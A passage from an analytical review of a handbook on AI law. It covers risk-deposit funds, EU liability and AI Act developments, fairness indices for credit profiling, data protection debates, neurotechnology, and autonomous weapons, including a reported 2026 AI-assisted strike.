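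The deposit would also do little for victims in the worst case, because 95 covers only 5% of a loss of 1,900. Schmidt and Voeneky say the company should pay the rest, but by then it would be bankrupt. Other companies' deposits would not help, since each covers only that company's own products. Schmidt and Voeneky chose this rule so that makers of safe products would not have to pay for dangerous ones, but it means the fund would not spread risk as an insurer would.

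A deposit of the full 1,900 would solve both problems. The company would have a 5% chance of losing it, so the average cost would be 95, which is exactly the right deterrent. The victims would receive the full amount. However, the deposit would be almost 16 times what the company has after a success. Few companies could raise that much, though arguably those that can't should not be selling B.

Schmidt and Voeneky reply to several other objections, including that start-ups may not have the money for the deposit. They expect investors to provide it, since it is returned if the product is safe, and say a state could help with products that it thinks serve the common good. The argument about investors is reasonable. But if the state pays the deposit, the company loses nothing when it is forfeited, so the incentive disappears.

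They prefer a fund to compulsory insurance because insurers might refuse to cover new products with little data, or might charge too much. The commission would have just as little data, but its advantage is that it has to set a figure and can revise it every year. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* supports this general approach. It recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, partly because regulators know little at first, but warns that people react to regulation. An obvious reaction here would be to sell the riskiest products through a subsidiary with few assets, so the commission would also have to look at the parent company's finances.

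To keep the experts independent, Schmidt and Voeneky would exclude people with close ties to a company and recruit from several disciplines. They point to commissions that already assess medicines and biotechnology in Germany. Finding independent experts will be harder for AI if the people who understand a new system best work for the company that built it.

The scheme is weakest against superhuman AI, which the authors treat as an unlikely but possibly existential risk. In their model, a company might build it anyway because the gains would be enormous and the company would not bear most of the losses. But no fund can compensate anyone for human extinction. Because companies pay only before selling a product, the scheme also would not apply to a system that caused a disaster during research. For this risk, governments would need powers over development, such as those envisaged in Metzinger's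 charter.

Matthias Paul, who writes about finance, is much less worried. According to Voeneky and colleagues, he thinks that AI in this sector usually creates no new risks and can reduce existing ones, and that the draft AI Act is a suitable way to regulate it. Schmidt and Voeneky fear that AI could destabilise the whole financial system, and cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated selling cut the value of US shares by nearly $1 trillion for several minutes. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a risk much older than computers, such as panic selling, can still become larger or faster. The right amount of capital depends on the size of the possible loss, even when the kind of risk is familiar.

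### Harm without an injury

The fund would pay for damage, but the law does not treat every harm from AI as damage. In *Responsible AI Liability Schemes* (2022), the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst divides the risks into safety risks and fundamental rights risks. Safety risks include death, injury and damage to property. She also includes damage to data, because losing customer files from a cloud server is as bad as losing the paper copies. Fundamental rights risks include discrimination, manipulation and total surveillance. Some harms are near the boundary between the two classes. Depression caused by an AI system is a safety risk, but stress that no doctor would diagnose as an illness is a fundamental rights risk.

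European law has four main grounds for making someone pay, and AI causes trouble for each:

| Ground | When someone has to pay | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | They caused harm on purpose or through carelessness | A system can do something unexpected although nobody was careless |
| Defect | Their product was not as safe as people may expect | Victims can rarely find the defect in a system that has learned from data |
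| Strict liability | They ran a dangerous activity, such as an airline, and it caused harm | It applies almost only to physical harm |
| Non-compliance | They broke a specific rule, such as one on data protection | It helps only where such a rule exists |

The last row is the only one that often covers violations of rights. One reason is that the law has to define unfair treatment by AI before it can compensate people for it, and this is much harder than defining an injury. Disappointing someone, unlike injuring them, does not breach a general duty. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk AI, which would have covered significant "immaterial" harm that led to an economic loss. Wendehorst objects that a job applicant could then claim compensation because an AI system had correctly ranked someone else higher.

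Wendehorst hoped the AI Act would supply that standard, but found the draft poorly suited to it. Many of its requirements, such as those on record-keeping, concern how companies develop a system, and a company can break them without wronging anyone. She suggested that poor records or bad training data should instead shift the burden of proof, so that the company has to show its system was sound.

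Wendehorst's most useful proposal is to make a business liable for its AI as it would be for an employee. If a bank clerk miscalculates a customer's credit score, the clerk or the bank is usually liable. If software makes the same mistake, nobody may be liable if the bank bought the program from a reputable supplier and monitored it properly. Under this rule, the bank would be liable whenever the software fell below the standard people can expect of a bank. The rule would work for both classes of risk, and a court would not have to find out why the software went wrong. Where no human could do the task, the court would compare the system with other available technology.

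For physical harm, she also wants strict liability for machines that are dangerous in themselves, such as heavy delivery vehicles in public places. The rule should apply whether a human or an AI is driving, because it makes little difference to the victim. She would exempt robot vacuum cleaners, since requiring every office to insure one would mainly benefit insurers. She rejects making robots themselves liable, because someone would still have to provide their money or insurance.

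### What Europe enacted

Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, traces the Act to voluntary ethics guidelines published in 2019 by a group of 52 experts, about half of them from industry. The guidelines set out seven requirements, including transparency and human oversight, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems resemble them. This fits Thomas Burri's argument in the handbook that ethical norms on AI pass into domestic law without engaging international law. China, by contrast, had no single AI law when Weixing Shen and Yun Liu wrote their chapter, so they pieced together the rules for algorithms from its civil code and its laws on data, privacy and online commerce.

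The EU adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. It bans some practices, such as emotion recognition at work and in schools, and imposes duties on high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, policing and credit. It exempts military AI. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft had lacked. Smuha is sceptical of the Act because it regulates AI much as the EU regulates toys and lifts, and leaves many of the important checks to the companies themselves. For example, a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even if it is on the high-risk list.

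Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act also doesn't give victims a right to compensation. In *Closing the Gap*, Arenos Karsten (2025) objects that the EU's AI rules concentrate on preventing harm and offer little or nothing to people who suffer it. The Parliament's 2020 liability proposal never became law. Jan von Hein's chapter is about the proposal's rules for cross-border cases, which he thought would have been a regrettable step backwards from Rome II, the existing EU regulation on which country's law applies.

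In September 2022 the Commission proposed its own AI Liability Directive. Liability would still have depended on fault, but the directive would have made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, could have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI position on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* welcomed the initiative, arguing that liability encourages companies to reduce risks before they release a product. The Commission gave up on the directive in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

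In 2024 the EU replaced its product liability rules with a new directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive follows Wendehorst on several points about safety. Software counts as a product, manufacturers remain liable for defects in later updates, and private individuals can claim for lost data. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. Wendehorst would not have required victims to establish a defect at all, as long as the accident was specifically related to the AI.

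Wendehorst wanted liability law to be based on safety law, but the new liability rules are due to apply about a year before the first of the postponed safety duties. The liability rules also don't change who is liable for most of her second class of risk, because discrimination and violations of privacy do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable under the directive. Someone an AI system unfairly rejects for a job or a loan must still rely on separate laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

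## Present-day harms: profiling, personal data, medicine and war

The handbook's fourth and fifth parts cover the laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data. The contributors disagree about how well those laws work when applied to AI.

### Profiling and the accurate but unfair score

Profiling means predicting what a person will do from statistics about groups they belong to. An employer might refuse to promote a young woman because other women her age often leave their careers, even though she has never considered leaving hers. In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the philosopher Wilfried Hinsch (2022) sympathises with her objection to being judged by her group, but thinks nobody could follow a general rule against judging people this way. Even a bank that looks only at an applicant's own payment history relies on how people with similar histories usually behave.

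Everyone profiles, so it matters who does it best. Hinsch thinks computers may be fairer than people because a program can weigh many variables and check its predictions against outcomes, while a loan officer uses a few crude stereotypes. He adds that people can monitor explicit programming more easily than intuition. This advantage is smaller for systems that learn their own rules, but an auditor can still test them on thousands of invented applicants, which nobody can do with a bank manager. A colleague in Shanghai told Hinsch that he would rather have his loan application screened by a computer than by an ill-informed and possibly corrupt manager.

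An accurate profile can still be unfair, because some people who fit it will not behave as predicted. Hinsch says a bank should not act on a prediction if it knows, or could easily find out, that the prediction is wrong for this applicant. He also thinks a profile is unfair if it misses most of the people it is meant to identify, since those it does identify are treated worse than others just like them. This second complaint seems weaker, because a speeding driver can hardly object that other speeders escaped, unless the police stop only drivers of one ethnic group.

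In his chapter, Hinsch combines the two kinds of error in a fairness index:

index = β × (C / A) − (D / B)

For a credit score, A is the number of applicants who would default, and C is how many of them the score flags. B is the number who would repay, and D is how many of them the score flags by mistake. The weight β depends on what is at stake. It should be low if wrongly flagging someone means punishing an innocent person, and high if missing a case means leaving a child with an abuser.

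Suppose 200 of 1,000 loan applicants would default. A strict score flags 160 of them, along with 160 of the 800 who would repay. A lenient score flags 100 defaulters and 40 good borrowers. The index multiplies the share of defaulters flagged by β, then subtracts the share of good borrowers flagged. With β at 1, the strict score gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the lenient one gets 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the strict score is fairer by this index. With β at 0.25, the strict score gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 and the lenient one gets 0.125 − 0.05 = 0.075, so the lenient score is fairer.

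The index can be very misleading when the thing it predicts is rare. If 10 of a million air passengers are terrorists, and a profile flags nine of them and 1% of everyone else, the index is 0.89 with β set to 1, but more than 99.9% of the people flagged are innocent. The index also combines results for all groups, so a profile could score well even if most of its mistakes were about one ethnic group.

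Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, now says that his earlier index was mistaken. He argues that a score is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable for every demographic group. Here is a made-up credit score that passes this test:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 300 | 150 |
| Refused a loan | 400 | 100 |
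| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 60% | 60% |
| Share of accepted applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Good borrowers refused | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

The bank is almost five times as likely to refuse a good borrower from Group 1. When groups have different default rates, a score generally can't be equally reliable for each group and also give good borrowers in each group the same chance of a loan. Many researchers conclude that there are two reasonable standards of fairness and that developers must choose between them. Hinsch objects that companies would then choose whichever standard made them more money. He thinks only the reliability of predictions is a matter of fair procedure, because the bank doesn't know who the good borrowers are when it decides. Whether society should accept the outcome in the last row of the table is a separate question of distributive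 justice.

This is a good defence of the bank, but it is no comfort to a reliable applicant from Group 1. It also depends heavily on the answer to the second question. If Group 1 defaults more often because past discrimination made its members poor, a procedurally fair score will help keep them poor.

### A right that already exists

In *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, the legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) thinks legislators could decide how to divide errors between groups. Her main claim, about the method behind a prediction, is that antidiscrimination law already contains the "right to reasonable inferences" that some scholars have called for as a new right.

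EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is legal only if it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Suppose a bank marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and most of them belong to an ethnic minority. A court could ask:

1. Does the address predict default? If it doesn't, the bank has no justification.
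2. Is there an equally good method that does less harm? Income and spending habits may well predict default better than an address.
3. Do the benefits outweigh the harm? The harm includes the refusals, the mistakes and the stigma of belonging to a group that the bank considers a bad risk.

A right to reasonable inferences already follows from the existing test, because an unsound method fails the first step. Under the second step, even a valid method is illegal if the bank could reasonably have used a less discriminatory one. Hinsch reaches a similar result through statistics. Self-employed women in a poor neighbourhood, for example, might default much less often than their neighbours, and a bank that ignores this makes predictions that are inaccurate as well as unfair.

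However, the right protects people only when a protected group is worse off, so people whose scores are marked down because they shop at night may have no claim. Most methodological standards are also missing, including how accurate a score must be and how much a bank must spend looking for a better one. Unlike a medicine, a scoring algorithm doesn't need approval under accepted scientific standards before it is sold. German law requires credit scores to use a scientifically recognised statistical procedure but doesn't specify how much error is acceptable. The evidence is also incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

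Von Ungern-Sternberg hoped that the AI Act would supply some of these standards, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Until they do, a rejected applicant would probably need a statistician and access to the bank's data to use the right. Her chapter sets aside the problem of proving discrimination, which may be the bigger obstacle in practice.

Von Ungern-Sternberg and Hinsch disagree about whether a credit score may use characteristics such as sex. Hinsch sees no reason to exclude sex in every case, and cites evidence that women may be better credit risks, so leaving it out could hurt them. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, leaves it out. Von Ungern-Sternberg thinks that classifying people by sex, race or religion is generally too harmful, even if the correlation is real. A bank that already has someone's income and payment history probably gains little from knowing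 their sex, so her position seems to have little downside.

### Does every use of data touch a right?

European courts treat personal data somewhat like property. If an organisation stores, copies or combines someone's data without consent, this counts as an infringement that needs a justification, even if it harms nobody. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, the legal scholar Ralf Poscher (2022) gives examples of the consequences. When he was vice dean of his law faculty, the university's alumni network refused to give him the addresses of the faculty's own graduates because they had not consented in writing. His doctor asked him to sign a form so that the assistants could call his name in the waiting room.

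With AI, the approach may also be unworkable, because nobody can list everything a self-learning system did with each piece of data. Poscher therefore proposes a "no-right thesis", under which data protection is not a separate fundamental right. It strengthens other rights, such as liberty and equality, by applying them earlier than usual. For example, people normally can't sue just because the police might one day break up their meeting. But if the state collects the names of everyone who attends, it has to justify doing so even if nobody has misused the list.

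Some risks would be too small to count. Poscher thinks people should accept everyday digital risks, just as courts do not make a city cut down healthy trees because one might fall in a storm. For larger risks, a court would examine the whole system and its effects. If the police use face recognition, for example, the law should require them to find other evidence before they arrest anyone.

Poscher's rule requires someone to estimate the risk in advance, but the risk depends on what people later do with the data. Von Ungern-Sternberg points out that internet platforms can infer someone's health or sexual orientation from ordinary online behaviour. The present rule is crude, but it doesn't require people to prove that a use of their data is dangerous. Under Poscher's rule, companies would be tempted to classify whatever they do as an everyday risk, so a regulator would have to set the threshold.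 The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also explicitly guarantees data protection. Poscher replies that this article rests on a misunderstanding and that the EU's highest court always cites it together with another right, but judges can't ignore the article.

### A separate law for AI

Boris Paal (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Data Protection Law*, wants legislators to consider a separate legal basis for AI, with different rules for different sectors and risks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to specify a purpose before they collect data, collect no more than they need for it, and delete the data afterwards. But AI developers want large amounts of data for purposes they may discover only later. Consent doesn't solve the problem, because people can't give informed consent to something the developer can't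 foresee. They can also withdraw consent, and Paal doubts that a developer could then always delete data it has used for training. This uncertainty is a financial risk for companies, because fines can reach 4% of their worldwide turnover.

Other works, including *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a later Cambridge volume, describe the same conflicts. These conflicts may not be a mistake. Paal says the drafters of the GDPR evidently did not consider how AI works, but according to FPF's *Why data protection legislation offers a powerful tool for regulating AI*, lawmakers created data protection law in the 1960s and 1970s in response to computers and the idea of future "thinking machines". A rule against collecting data for unknown purposes may therefore be working as intended when it hinders AI.

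A special rule for AI would also give companies an incentive to choose AI over ordinary statistics, because they could have more freedom to use the same data, even if the AI was more intrusive. Legislators could avoid this by basing the rules on sector and risk, as Paal also suggests, without mentioning AI.

The EU is moving in Paal's direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws to cut costs for business (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The changes to the AI Act are already in force, but the changes to data protection are not. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to make AI training easier but keep the GDPR's definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*,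 2026). The campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" (*AI*, 2026), and Rudl also expects it to weaken data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

South Korea shows how a separate legal basis can work in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used AI to help trace infected people's contacts instead of imposing strict lockdowns. Sangchul Park, Yong Lim and Haksoo Ko write in their chapter that the country's strict data protection law was the biggest hurdle. According to Voeneky and colleagues' summary, the government overcame it by reactivating a separate framework from 2015 that gave agencies extensive powers to process personal data for epidemiology. This framework was much narrower than a general exception for AI because it covered only one purpose. Even so, a record of someone's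 movements can reveal an affair or a religion, so such a law also needs limits on who sees the data and for how long.

### Medicine, brains, boards and voters

Christoph Krönke is more satisfied with existing law than Paal. He examines health "alter egos", which are AI systems that collect data about a person and propose diagnoses. He finds that EU law on data protection and medical devices regulates them appropriately, provided it stays open to new developments. For medical AI in general, Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor and Johanne Giesecke recommend the World Medical Association's codes of professional ethics as a guide for international standards. Doctors already know these codes, but the codes do not directly bind software companies.

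Philipp Kellmeyer writes about neurotechnology, which records or alters brain activity. Some people want new human rights, or "neurorights", to protect brain activity from intrusion. Kellmeyer thinks that existing human rights are a sufficient basis for protecting mental privacy and integrity, but that people need practical ways to enforce them in court. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It is not legally binding, so it doesn't meet Kellmeyer's main demand for rights that people can enforce.

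Boris Essmann and Oliver Mueller ask what such devices could add to a person's life. They propose a list of "cyberbilities", capabilities that arise when a person and a machine act together. For example, a paralysed person might speak through a brain implant. The list is useful in a debate about privacy because a device that protects its user's data perfectly may still do little for the user.

Jan Lieder thinks AI could improve company boards but also destabilise corporate governance, and he wants scholars to work out how it affects directors' duties and liability. Thomas looks to the ban on "concerted practices", which covers coordination short of a formal agreement, to deal with the colluding pricing programs. Mathias Risse argues that AI changes how citizens make decisions together, and even the citizens themselves. He thinks it could greatly strengthen democracy, but only if technologists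 and citizens engage with ethics and political thought.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Ebrahim Afsah argues that existing rules can cover most of the risks AI creates for national security. Autonomous weapons are a hard case for this view because they can select and attack targets without further human instructions. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines three arguments against them, and according to Voeneky and colleagues he concludes that some of these fail to show a moral difference from older weapons. Comparisons with older weapons do weaken all three:

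- **Responsibility gaps.** Perhaps nobody is to blame when the weapon kills the wrong person. But a commander who uses a weapon despite knowing that it might do this can be blamed for taking the risk, as with artillery.
- **Human dignity.** A machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes. Neither can a landmine.
- **Human agency.** A soldier can decide at the last moment not to shoot, and a machine cannot show mercy. This is a real loss compared with a soldier holding a rifle, but much less of one compared with a missile that nobody can recall.

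Leveringhaus's own objection is that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. An artillery crew knows roughly where a shell will land, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack. This matters legally as well as morally, because commanders must weigh expected civilian deaths against the military advantage. But some autonomous weapons are more predictable than others, and a system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea is fairly predictable. The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting where and against what people use these weapons than for banning them completely.

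Dustin Lewis discusses all military uses of AI, including in detention and humanitarian work. He argues that international law presupposes that humans carry out its duties, and that armed forces should therefore use AI only in ways that humans can administer, discern, attribute, understand and assess. This condition covers more than a ban on autonomous weapons would, since it also applies when AI only helps people choose targets.

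A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows why that matters. The US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in the war. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

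Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

To meet Lewis's condition, the person who approved the strike would have needed to know how old the intelligence was and to have had time to check it. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can check targets at once, so the pace does not prove that anyone rushed this one. The state answers for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. It is much harder to say which person or program made the mistake, and outsiders cannot assess this while the findings are secret. If old intelligence was the main cause, officers could have made the same error without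 AI, but AI may have let them act on bad information faster and on a larger scale.

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, and one might not have applied to Minab if a human did make the final decision. A group of government experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had a mandate to agree on the elements of an international instrument by 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block agreement.
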